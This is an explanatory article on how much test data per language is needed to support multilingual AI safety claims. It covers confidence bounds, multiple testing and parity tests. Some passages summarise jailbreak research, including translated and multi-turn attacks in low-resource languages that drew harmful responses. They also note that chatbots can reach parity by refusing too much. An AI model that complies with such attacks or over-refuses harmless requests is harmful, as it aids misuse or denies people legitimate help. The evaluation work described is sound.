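# How much evidence per language is needed to claim that a safety property holds in every language

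## What it means to claim that a safety property holds in every language

Multilingual safety evaluation means testing AI systems, mostly large language models, for harmful behaviour in more than one language. Testers prompt a system in each language, grade the responses as safe or unsafe, and count the failures. People speak more than 7,000 languages and testers cover only a handful, so any claim about safety "in all languages" is an inference from a sample. The strength of that inference depends on how many prompts were used, how many responses a human graded, and which languages the testers chose.

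A safety property is a statement about a system's behaviour that a test can check, such as "the system helps with fewer than 1% of harmful requests". Suppose a developer puts 5,000 harmful requests to a chatbot in English and 50 in Swahili. The chatbot helps with ten of the English requests and none of the Swahili ones, and the developer announces that it is safe in all languages. This imbalance is realistic. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French. One French test set holds about 15,000 prompts, a well-known Swahili one holds 315, and one Hausa set holds 14.

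The developer's sentence can express four different claims. In each of them the tolerance, the highest failure rate that the claim allows, is 1%.

- The average failure rate is low. The developer needs prompts from the whole range of languages, and a stated rule for how much each language counts in the average.
- Every tested language is below the tolerance. This takes enough prompts in each language, taken alone, to rule out a failure rate above 1% there.
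- No language is much worse than English. Here the developer needs comparable prompts in both languages, a stated margin, and enough data to rule out a gap wider than that margin.
- Untested languages are below the tolerance too. For this the developer needs a reason to expect untested languages to behave like tested ones, such as a random choice of which languages to test, or a pattern among the tested languages that predicts the rest.

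One of these claims can be true when another is false. If the chatbot had helped with five of the 50 Swahili requests, or 10%, the combined failure rate would still look fine at 0.3% (15 failures in 5,050 prompts). A language can also match English and still exceed the tolerance, for example if both fail at 5%. And a language within the tolerance can fail eight times as often as English, at 0.8% against 0.1%. That gap may still matter in law. Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) point out in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds of language, and argue that uneven safety standards could breach it.

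A claim that a safety property holds in every language is mostly a claim about untested languages, because nearly all languages are untested. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in its July 2026 brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* that most multilingual safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts) cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, or under 0.3%. Benchmarks cover few languages even when combined. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 51 multilingual benchmarks of every kind, from translation to mathematics, which together cover 219 languages. Only about 25 pairings of a dataset with a language tested safety or toxicity, almost all of them in better-resourced languages.

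A low-resource language has little digital text, so it has little training data and few evaluation prompts. Kanepajs and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the world's languages are low-resource, with 1.2 billion speakers. In practice, they count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. Researchers who use that threshold class Swahili as low-resource, but Onuoha and colleagues call it mid-resource because it has more test sets than Hausa. The supply of test sets is probably the more useful measure for planning an evaluation.

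### From a sample to a bound

The failure rate is the share of possible cases, within a defined set, in which the system violates the safety property. Nobody can observe it directly, because the possible Swahili requests are practically endless. The developer has only a sample, the 50 prompts actually tried.

A system can produce no failures in a sample and still have a failure rate well above zero. If it fails on 2% of Swahili prompts, twice the tolerance, it still has about a 36% chance of passing 50 independently chosen prompts without a failure. Testers therefore compute an upper confidence bound, using a method whose result is at or above the true failure rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. For 50 prompts and no failures, the bound is 5.8%. The developer may say, at that level of confidence, that the chatbot fails on no more than about one Swahili request in 17, which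 is a much weaker claim than "safe". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same calculation for a widely used English set of 520 harmful prompts, where a run with no failures yields a bound of 0.57%. Kaur wants laboratories to publish such bounds instead of reporting only that they found no harmful output, since they already have the necessary data.

Power is the probability that a test confirms a true claim. The Swahili test has zero power, because even if the chatbot never fails, 50 prompts can only show that its failure rate is below 5.8%, and the tolerance is 1%. Failing to confirm the claim is therefore no evidence that the chatbot is unsafe. The developer's mistake was to treat an inconclusive test as confirmation that it is safe.

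A comparison between languages also needs statistical power, and usually more of it, because the tester has to distinguish a real gap from the sampling error in both rates. Kaur makes the equivalent point about comparing models, that a benchmark can be large enough to bound one model's failure rate but too small to detect a difference between two.

### A failure rate belongs to a set of prompts

A claim about a model's failure rate in Swahili is incomplete unless it specifies the prompts. In Kaur's account, the rate depends on the model, the method of eliciting responses, the scoring rule, the threat under study and the sampling, so a tester can change the rate without changing the model. Onuoha and colleagues describe a test in which translated jailbreaks, prompts designed to talk a model out of its refusals, drew unsafe responses from a 2023 model about 83% of the time in Swahili. Researchers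 who repeated the work in 2026 found that developers had largely blocked single translated prompts, but that conversations over several turns in low-resource languages still drew harmful responses roughly 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. A developer who tested only single prompts could therefore truthfully report a low failure rate for those prompts.

The kind of harm matters as well. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed tests of whether AI agents working in Swahili would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Onuoha and colleagues regard this as serious work, but warn against treating it as an evaluation of "Swahili safety", because it did not cover hate speech, self-harm or jailbreaks.

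Ordinary use and deliberate misuse also define different sets of messages. For ordinary use, the set is the messages that Swahili speakers actually send, most of them harmless. For misuse, it is the messages that people seeking harmful help would send, and those people need not know any Swahili, since they can use a translation tool. The Frontier Model Forum recommends broader language coverage for adversarial testing because an attacker can exploit a language that few ordinary users write in. Which of the four claims is most useful therefore depends on the kind of use. An average weighted by numbers of users describes how often people run into a failure in daily use. That average matters little against an attacker who can choose the language, because safety then depends on the weakest language.

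Kaur measured part of the difference between these sets by comparing two standard collections of harmful English prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to one another and under 0.06 to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so how well the benchmarks represent misuse has not been measured. Finding no failures on one set of prompts does not limit how high the failure rate could be on another unless the tester can argue for a link between them.

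Even for one kind of prompt, a safety claim can cover either the exact questions in a benchmark or the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates performance on the two. Estimates for the wider population are more uncertain because the selection of questions adds its own error. Any claim about future Swahili requests requires an estimate for the wider population.

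In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that a public authority should set both the tolerance and the set of inputs before anyone measures anything, because acceptable risk is a value judgement and a statistical test can only apply that judgement once someone has made it. Aviation regulators already work this way by requiring that a critical function such as flight control have a probability of failure of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to demonstrate safety but sets no numerical limit.

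### Why small languages have small evaluation sets

Running the prompts is the cheap part of testing a safety property in many languages. Kanepajs and colleagues put 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to five models in each of the 24 official EU languages, and the roughly 24,000 responses cost an estimated $134.54 in access fees. They translated the prompts with Google Translate and had another model grade the answers. When they checked a subset by hand, they found that 2 of the 19 "harmful" prompts that models had complied with in Latvian had become harmless in translation. Catching these errors in the test required someone who reads Latvian.

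For many languages, it is hard to find a qualified native speaker to check a safety benchmark. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, had human checks in only four of them, with a single validator, because qualified native speakers were so scarce. It set a pass mark for translation quality from that small sample and applied it to seven languages that had no expert validator. Onuoha and colleagues noticed that the Hausa policy texts were released despite scoring 66 against a pass mark of 70. The Swahili texts, produced by the same procedure, scored 93.

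Other projects recruited native speakers for each language. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak prompts in seven African languages, hired two per language through a freelancing site and paid them $0.50 a prompt. *AfriGuard* (2026) used three native annotators and a coordinator per language, or 30 annotators and 10 coordinators in total. At *TukaBench*'s rate, a thousand prompts cost only $500 per annotator. The larger expense is presumably recruiting, screening and supervising a new team for every language, because a team hired for Hausa can't label Amharic.

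Even widely spoken languages can be hard to test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes in ten languages. Cantonese has over 85 million speakers, but its portion of the test had 148 prompts, compared with 699 in the full set. Machine translation kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin and mixing in the wrong characters, and the Canadian team that handled it reported "massive post-editing efforts". Most of the ten languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking. The institutes wanted a mix of better- and worse-resourced languages, and they had native expertise in all of those they used. This was a sensible way to choose, but it makes the ten a poor random sample of the world's languages.

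For the most serious hazards, such as pathogens or malware, graders have to judge whether a response would really help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum therefore asks for both native fluency and technical expertise, but few people have both. Hiring freelance translators is also awkward, because the prompts may contain dangerous details and export-control law can restrict who may see them. Each added language exposes the material to more translators and software.

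An evaluator will usually have plenty of data in a few languages and very little in the others. There are three main ways to draw a conclusion from such results. A parity requirement allows a language's failure rate to exceed that of a reference language, usually English, by no more than a stated margin. A pooled estimate is a single failure rate computed from the results of all languages together. This gives a larger sample but can hide a high failure rate in one language. A hierarchical model treats each language's failure rate as a draw from a shared distribution and estimates all the rates jointly, so an estimate for Swahili based on 50 prompts also draws on results from the other languages. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) traces earlier proposals to use such models for types of benchmark task and for subgroups in algorithmic fairness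 research.

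## How many prompts each language needs

The simplest way to test a safety property in many languages is to test each language separately, using only its own results. The number of prompts then depends on the tolerance, the confidence level and the number of failures the tester will accept. It does not depend on how many people speak the language or how many requests they could make, so Hausa needs as many prompts as English.

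### A test with no failures

Suppose a chatbot fails on a share p of all possible Swahili requests, and a tester picks n of those requests at random. Each one goes well with probability 1 − p, so all of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as p grows. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

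A chatbot whose failure rate is above the bound would get through the test without a failure less than 5% of the time.

Taking logarithms of the formula gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the rate of bad reactions is probably below 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500.

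| Prompts, with no failures | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (a Hausa test set) | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| 48 | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 148 (the Cantonese part of the government institutes' joint test) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 315 (a Swahili test set) | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Of the three real test sets, only the Swahili one could show that a chatbot meets a 1% tolerance, and only if the chatbot never failed on it. Even a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have about a 27% chance of failing at least once on the set's 315 prompts.

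A 1% tolerance requires at least 299 prompts per language. A 5% tolerance requires 59 and a 0.1% tolerance requires 2,995, because the number of prompts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the tolerance. Aviation's tolerance of one in a billion would require about three billion prompts per language, so nobody will demonstrate it by testing alone.

### Allowing some failures

If the plan is 299 prompts with no failures allowed, a single failure raises the upper bound to 1.6%, which is above the 1% tolerance, so the chatbot fails. The tester can instead plan a longer test that allows a few failures. The plan is valid if a chatbot with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass no more than 5% of the time. That requires 473 prompts with one failure allowed, 628 with two and 773 with three. The observed failure rate must still be well below the tolerance. With 773 prompts, for example, it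 can be at most 0.39%.

The tester has to set the number of prompts and the number of allowed failures before starting. Suppose a tester plans on 299 prompts with no failures allowed, but would extend the test to 473 prompts if one failed, because the longer test allows one failure. The chatbot then has two ways to pass, so if its true failure rate is 1%, it will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

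### Which interval to use

These are all Clopper-Pearson bounds, named after the statisticians who published the method in 1934. People often call the method "exact" because it works directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures.

Evaluators who publish error bars mostly use a normal approximation instead. They compute a standard error of √(f(1 − f)/n), where f is the observed failure rate, and add 1.645 standard errors to f to get a 95% upper bound. With no failures, f and the standard error are both zero, so the upper bound is 0%. This would mean the chatbot never fails in Swahili, whether it was tested on 50 prompts or one.

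This error is common when the true failure rate is low. A chatbot that fails on 1% of requests has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 prompts without a failure, so a bound that should be right in 95% of tests is right in only about 40%. The approximation is still poor at 299 prompts. A chatbot exactly at the 1% tolerance would pass about 20% of the time, because the formula gives too low a bound after one failure as well as after none.

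In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the problem on 80,000 simulated evaluations. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. This may understate the problem for safety tests, because the simulated models' true scores were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and few safety tests have failure rates near the middle of that range.

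Bowyer and colleagues advise against the approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. That cut-off is too low for rare failures. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, even 1,000 prompts produce no failures 37% of the time, and the approximate bound is then zero again. The number of failures the tester can expect to see matters more than the number of prompts. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the approximation's accuracy is erratic and concluded that textbook advice on when it is safe "cannot be trusted".

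The main alternative to Clopper-Pearson is the Wilson interval, from 1927. Wilson's method evaluates each candidate failure rate using the standard error that rate implies, so the interval does not shrink to zero width when there are no failures. Its one-sided 95% upper bound for a test with no failures is 2.71/(n + 2.71). For 50 prompts, that is 5.1%, compared with 5.8% from Clopper-Pearson. A 1% tolerance would need 268 clean prompts instead of 299.

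Many statisticians prefer the Wilson interval. Brown and colleagues recommend it and a similar Bayesian interval for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues also favour it, and call Clopper-Pearson, the exact method, too conservative in practice. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives formulas for the extra sample size that the exact method requires.

For a pass-or-fail safety claim, Clopper-Pearson is probably the better choice. Wilson's method is designed to give the right error rate on average across possible failure rates, but a safety test needs the right error rate at the tolerance. A chatbot with a failure rate of 1% would pass the 268-prompt test 6.8% of the time, more than the 5% the developer promised. Clopper-Pearson is also barely overcautious at the efficient sample sizes of 299, 473, 628 and 773 prompts, where a chatbot exactly at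 the tolerance passes between 4.9% and 5% of the time. The difference between the two methods also shrinks as the number of failures grows. For three failures in 773 prompts, Wilson gives an upper bound of 0.97% and Clopper-Pearson gives 1.0%.

A tester should also check which kind of interval the software returns. Most packages default to a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end is a one-sided 97.5% bound. With that bound, a 1% tolerance requires 368 prompts with no failures.

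Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a prior, a starting belief about the failure rate. Their default prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With it, a 1% tolerance requires 298 clean prompts, one fewer than without the prior. Only a more informative prior would reduce the number much, and for a language with few prompts, the obvious source is results from other languages.

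### Claims about all languages and lists of languages

A developer with results in 20 languages can either claim that the chatbot is below the tolerance in all 20 or publish a list of the languages in which it is below the tolerance.

A claim that all 20 languages pass needs no correction for the number of languages. The tester can test each language at the 5% level, and the developer makes the claim only if every language passes. Suppose the claim is false because the chatbot fails on 3% of Hausa requests. Hausa then has less than a 5% chance of passing its test, so the developer has less than a 5% chance of making the false claim. Requiring the other 19 languages to pass can only lower that chance. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and it is valid even if results in different languages are correlated.

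The FDA, the US drug regulator, applies the same reasoning to trials of migraine treatments that must relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. In its guidance, the FDA does not ask for a multiple-testing correction in such trials, because a drug succeeds only if it shows both effects.

A list of languages is different because each entry is a separate chance to be wrong. If the chatbot's failure rate were exactly at the tolerated limit in all 20 languages, each language would have about a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, at least one language would wrongly make the list about 64% of the time. The FDA gives a similar calculation for drugs. If a drug has to succeed on only one of ten independent measures, and each has a 2.5% chance of a false success, an ineffective drug will pass about 22% of the time.

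The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 languages, each test can have an error rate of at most 0.25%. Replacing 0.05 with 0.0025 in the formula raises the requirement from 299 clean prompts to 597. The requirement grows slowly as more languages are tested, because it depends on the logarithm of the permitted error rate. If 100 languages are tested, each one on the list needs 757 clean prompts. With 7,000 languages, each would need about 1,180.

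Holm's method is a more powerful version of the Bonferroni correction. It ranks the languages by strength of evidence, tests the strongest at 0.05/20, the next at 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first language that misses its threshold. It always certifies at least as many languages as Bonferroni, but it can't make up for too few prompts. If every language has 299 clean prompts, the evidence is equally strong for all of them, and none meets the first threshold.

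Correcting for multiple comparisons can change conclusions even when there is plenty of data. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation results, applied Holm's method to the 36 pairwise comparisons among nine models, using their published scores on a test of 14,042 questions. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer statistically significant.

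With 299 clean prompts in each of 20 languages, a developer may claim that all 20 are below the tolerance, but a developer who applies a Bonferroni correction to the same results can't put even Swahili on a list of languages that passed. The thresholds differ because the two developers would have responded differently to a failure. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a single failure in Hausa would have stopped the developer from claiming anything, while a developer making a list would still have certified the other 19. So a developer who plans an all-or-nothing test and sees Hausa fail can't use the uncorrected threshold to announce the other 19, or quietly drop Hausa and claim that "all tested languages" passed.

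### The chance that a safe system passes

The intersection-union test protects well against false claims, but it makes true claims hard to confirm. Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.1% of requests in each of 20 languages, which is a tenth of the 1% tolerance. In any one language, it has a 74% chance of answering 299 prompts without a failure. The chance that it does this in all 20 is that probability raised to the 20th power, or about 0.25%. The developer would therefore almost always fail to confirm that the chatbot is within the tolerance in every language.

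Allowing a few failures helps a great deal:

| Failures allowed per language | Prompts per language | Prompts in 20 languages | Chance of passing in one language | Chance of passing in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5,980 | 74% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 473 | 9,460 | 92% | 18% |
| 2 | 628 | 12,560 | 97% | 59% |
| 3 | 773 | 15,460 | 99.2% | 85% |

All four plans give the same protection against a false claim. The longer ones cost up to 2.6 times as much and make the test several hundred times more likely to confirm a true claim. *TukaBench* paid its annotators $0.50 a prompt. Not counting recruitment, using one annotator per prompt for all 15,460 prompts would cost about $7,700 at that rate, which a large developer could easily afford.

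Testing more languages requires more prompts in each one. With 100 languages, the plan that allows three failures gives the same chatbot only a 45% chance of passing in every language. Allowing five failures in 1,049 prompts per language brings that chance back to about 93%.

The required number of prompts also depends heavily on how safe the chatbot is. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the tolerance, it has less than an even chance of passing the 773-prompt test in one language and practically no chance of passing in all 20. An 80% chance of passing everywhere would take roughly 4,500 prompts per language. The developer doesn't know the true rate in advance and has to estimate it, perhaps from a small pilot or from the results in English, though a good estimate for English may be far too optimistic for Hausa.

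These calculations treat the languages as independent. If the testers translate one set of source prompts into every language, the same prompts will tend to fail in multiple languages, and the chance of passing in every language will be higher. In the extreme case, where a prompt that fails in one language fails in all of them, a system passes the zero-failure plan in every language 74% of the time. Real systems will fall between this case and full independence.

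Drug trials lose power in the same way. The FDA gives the example of a trial that must succeed on two independent measures. If each has an 80% chance of success, the trial has a 64% chance of succeeding on both, so the FDA advises trial designers to think carefully before requiring more than two. It accepts a larger sample as a way to recover the lost power, but not a looser error rate on each measure, because that would weaken the evidence on all of them. Likewise, testing each of 20 languages at the 20% level would make the claim much easier to confirm, but a chatbot that was unsafe only in Hausa would have up to a one-in-five chance of passing the Hausa test.

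### Why repeated responses do not replace new prompts

Good Swahili prompts are scarce and model responses are easy to generate, so a tester may run each prompt several times. Six responses to each of 50 prompts can be weaker evidence than one response to each of 300 prompts, even though both give the 300 responses that appear to be enough for a 1% tolerance.

Whether 300 responses to 50 prompts are enough depends on how the chatbot fails. If it has the same 2% chance of giving a harmful response to every prompt, each response is a separate chance to catch a failure, and the chance of seeing none in 300 is about 0.2%. But it might instead always fail on 2% of prompts, such as those in a particular dialect, and never on the others. Then there is a 36% chance that the 50 prompts include none that cause failures, in which case repeating them will never reveal one.

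The tester usually doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth. Only the bound for 50 prompts, 5.8%, holds in every case.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the variance of an average score, which is the square of its standard error. It applies to a test with n questions, each answered K times:

variance = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n

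The variance between questions comes from some questions being harder than others, and the variance within questions comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Collecting more answers per question shrinks only the within-question term, while adding more questions shrinks both.

In Miller's worked example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Answering every question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, while doubling the number of questions cuts it by half. It takes four answers per question to match that, and no number of repeats can cut the variance by more than two-thirds, the same reduction as tripling the number of questions. Repeats would help even less in a safety test where the model refuses almost every time on most prompts and complies almost every time on a few.

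Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two terms data noise and prediction noise, and notes that rerunning a fixed set of questions can neither reveal nor reduce data noise. But Wang also found that reruns can be very useful for comparing two models. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the data noise cancels out, and prediction noise is usually most of what remains. On a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest difference a tester could reliably detect between two models was 11 percentage points with the basic method. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4 points. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and the cancellation doesn't help with a claim about a single system's failure rate.

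Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, so at zero its responses barely vary. Miller shows that this can simply move variance from within questions to between them. In one example, it triples the variance that repeating questions can't reduce. It can also change the average score, so a developer who tests at zero and deploys at another setting has measured a slightly different system.

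Rewording a prompt has limits similar to those of rerunning it. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions on each of two safety-related traits and expanded each question into six paraphrases, giving 180 prompts per trait. Kaplan still treated the 30 original questions as the independent units, because answers to paraphrases of the same question are correlated. If no failures occurred, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5% with 30 independent questions, but only 1.7% if all 180 prompts counted separately.

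Repeats have one good use in safety testing, which is to account for attackers who ask again after a refusal. If a chatbot has a 10% chance of complying with a particular request, it has a 47% chance of complying at least once in six attempts. A developer can define a failure as at least one harmful response in six attempts, then test 299 different prompts six times each to show that fewer than 1% of prompts fail. This claim is stricter than one about single responses, but the repeats don't reduce the number of different prompts needed.

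### Error bars that are too small

Published evaluations often treat related results as independent, and so report too much certainty. Miller checked a reading-comprehension test that has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while one that accounts for this grouping gave 1.34. The test was therefore about as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on tests of this kind are probably too narrow. Translating one prompt into many languages also creates a group of related results.

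Other evaluators measure only the variation between reruns. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of fewer than 100 tasks for AI agents, for publishing confidence intervals that ignore the choice of tasks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reanalysed Terminal-Bench's results. The published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16. Messing also quotes a system card, the safety document published with a model, in which OpenAI acknowledges that resampling attempts at the same problems "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

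Messing also looked at sources of error beyond the questions, including the wording of instructions and the choice of automated judge. In two applications, to safety and to political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones were two to three times as large. Relying on the usual formula would have made a tester as overconfident as counting every prompt between four and eleven times.

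Adding prompts does not correct this kind of error. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two responses is better, Messing used a single judge and a single wording to estimate the average result across several of each. The 95% intervals were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the right value only 78% of the time, because the larger sample produced a narrower interval around a slightly wrong number. The same could happen to a developer who tests 3,000 prompts in Swahili and reports a bound of 0.1%. The formula assumes every grade is correct, so if the judge regularly misses one kind of harmful response in Swahili, the true failure rate could be many times higher. Messing's data are all in English, so they don't show how large such errors are in other languages.

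When prompts are limited, it makes sense to vary other parts of the procedure, such as the judge and the wording of the grading instructions, before repeating it unchanged. In Messing's safety application, with 141 responses, using three judges and three wordings cut the projected standard error by 49% but required nine times as many grades as a single pass. Going to five wordings and eight repetitions of every grade required 120 times as many and cut the error by only a further 5%.

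## What it takes to show parity between languages

Testing each language alone requires a tolerance, and somebody has to choose it. A parity requirement uses English as the standard instead: whatever the chatbot's failure rate is in English, the rate in Hausa must be about the same. A developer can make "about the same" precise in three ways:

- The two failure rates are equal.
- The Hausa rate exceeds the English rate by less than a fixed margin, such as 2 percentage points.
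- The Hausa rate is less than a fixed multiple of the English rate, such as twice as high.

No test can confirm that two rates are exactly equal. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to medical trials that face the same problem, notes that this would take an infinite sample. A practical test instead limits either the difference between the rates (a margin) or their ratio, and the two limits give very different answers when failures are rare. A chatbot that fails on 0.1% of English requests and 0.8% of Hausa requests is well within a 2-point margin, although it fails eight times as often in Hausa. A chatbot that fails on 30% of English requests and 33% of Hausa requests exceeds that margin, but the ratio is only 1.1.

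A ratio probably suits rare harms better, but testing it takes many prompts because its precision depends on the number of failures rather than the number of prompts. If the true failure rates in two languages are equal, a tester who wants an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is below 2 needs enough prompts to produce about 25 failures in each language. That takes about 830 prompts per language if the chatbot fails on 3% of requests, and about 8,600 if it fails on 0.3%.

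### Two error rates for a safety classifier

A safety classifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a harmful message that it labels safe, and a false positive is a harmless message that it flags. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a criterion called equalized odds, which requires both error rates to be the same in every group. A weaker criterion in the paper, equal opportunity, requires only that people who deserve the good outcome have the same chance of getting it. For languages, this could mean that harmless messages get through equally often in Hausa and English. A safety claim also needs the false-negative rate, because that is the share of harmful messages the classifier misses.

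Matching only one error rate is easy. Most classifiers give each message a score and flag those above a threshold. If the classifier misses more harmful messages in Hausa, the developer can lower the Hausa threshold until the false-negative rates match, but the classifier will then flag more harmless Hausa messages. Hardt and colleagues show how to adjust the thresholds for each group so that both rates match while minimizing expected loss. They also point out that a classifier can satisfy equalized odds by giving the same answer to everything. One that flags every message has a false-negative rate of 0% and a false-positive rate of 100% in every language.

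Chatbots can also achieve parity on harmful prompts by refusing too much. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without safety training, and finds that models can lose more usefulness in some languages than in others even when they refuse harmful prompts at nearly the same rate in each.

### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

Suppose a chatbot fails on 2 of 100 English prompts and 6 of 100 Hausa prompts. The gap is 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.8, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to 9.4 points. (A method based on Wilson intervals gives −1.9 to 10.6.) The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. This does not establish parity, because the interval also includes a Hausa failure rate 9 points higher than the English one.

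A test this small would usually miss a large gap. If the true rates were 2% and 6%, it would detect a significant difference only about 30% of the time. With fewer prompts, it would detect one even less often, so a developer who treats "no significant difference" as parity has a reason to test Hausa as little as possible.

Researchers often make the mistake of claiming equivalence because a test found no significant difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies that investigated or concluded equivalence between treatments, and in 59 of them the researchers made this mistake. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) checked 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original and found that no margin had been stated in advance for any of them. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a method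 that certifies a model as fair when the confidence intervals for its gaps between groups contain zero.

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) describe this as a question of who bears the burden of proof. An "optimist" presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" presumes the opposite. They warn that the optimist's rule may encourage developers to "look the other way". In their tests on standard datasets, more data tended to raise the optimist's score rather than lower it, but the extra data was also used to train the models. Extra test prompts don't improve a chatbot, so the worry still applies to safety testing.

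Presuming parity is reasonable when the aim is to find violations rather than to certify that there are none. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) presumes that every group is within a tolerance and flags those with strong evidence of a violation. An auditor could use this method to publish a reliable list of languages with excessive gaps. A language's absence from the list would not be evidence of parity, because the auditor might have tested only 50 prompts in that language.

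### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. The tester sets a margin before seeing the data, computes an upper confidence bound for the gap, and confirms parity only if the bound is below the margin. With 2 failures in English and 6 in Hausa, the one-sided 95% bound is 4 + 1.645 × 2.76, or about 8.5 points. The developer may claim that Hausa is no more than 8.5 points worse than English, which is far above a 2-point margin. An equivalence test also has to rule out Hausa being much safer than English, which a safety claim rarely needs.

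The number of prompts required in each language is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × V / margin²

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. V is the variance that one prompt in each language contributes to the gap. If the tester uses different prompts in the two languages and the chatbot fails on 3% in both, V is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0582. Testing against a 2-point margin then takes about 900 prompts per language.

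That figure assumes the two languages have no true gap. If the chatbot fails on 4% of Hausa prompts and 3% of English ones, the claim still holds but is much harder to confirm, because only 1 point separates the true gap from the margin. The tester would need about 4,200 prompts per language.

With enough data, a gap can be statistically significant and still count as parity. Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026), in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, tested a detector of AI-generated speech made by Resemble AI, where most of them work. They counted two groups as equivalent if the 99% confidence interval for the gap between them stayed within 2 percentage points of zero. The detector was right 98.7% of the time for speakers from the eastern United States and 97.7% for those from the west. The interval for that gap ran from 0.3 to 1.7 points, so the gap was statistically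 significant but within the margin. When they randomly split smaller sets of recordings into halves of 1,280, two of the four comparisons failed the equivalence test because the intervals were too wide.

The 2-point margin in this test was quite wide, larger than the detector's overall error rate of 1.7%. The detector made errors on 1.3% of eastern recordings and 2.3% of western ones, nearly 1.8 times the eastern rate.

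*Equivalence and noninferiority trials* says that the margin in a medical trial should at the very least be smaller than the standard treatment's proven benefit over a placebo. Otherwise a new drug that does nothing could count as "non-inferior." A similar rule could work for languages. If safety training cut a chatbot's failure rate in English from 10% to 3%, a margin of 7 points would let a Hausa version pass even if it had gained nothing from the training.

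A tester without an agreed margin can still report how large a gap the data can't rule out. Kaplan does this with an "equivalence bound", the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. In the Hausa example, it would be 8.5 points either way. Readers can then decide whether that is small enough.

### What parallel prompts add

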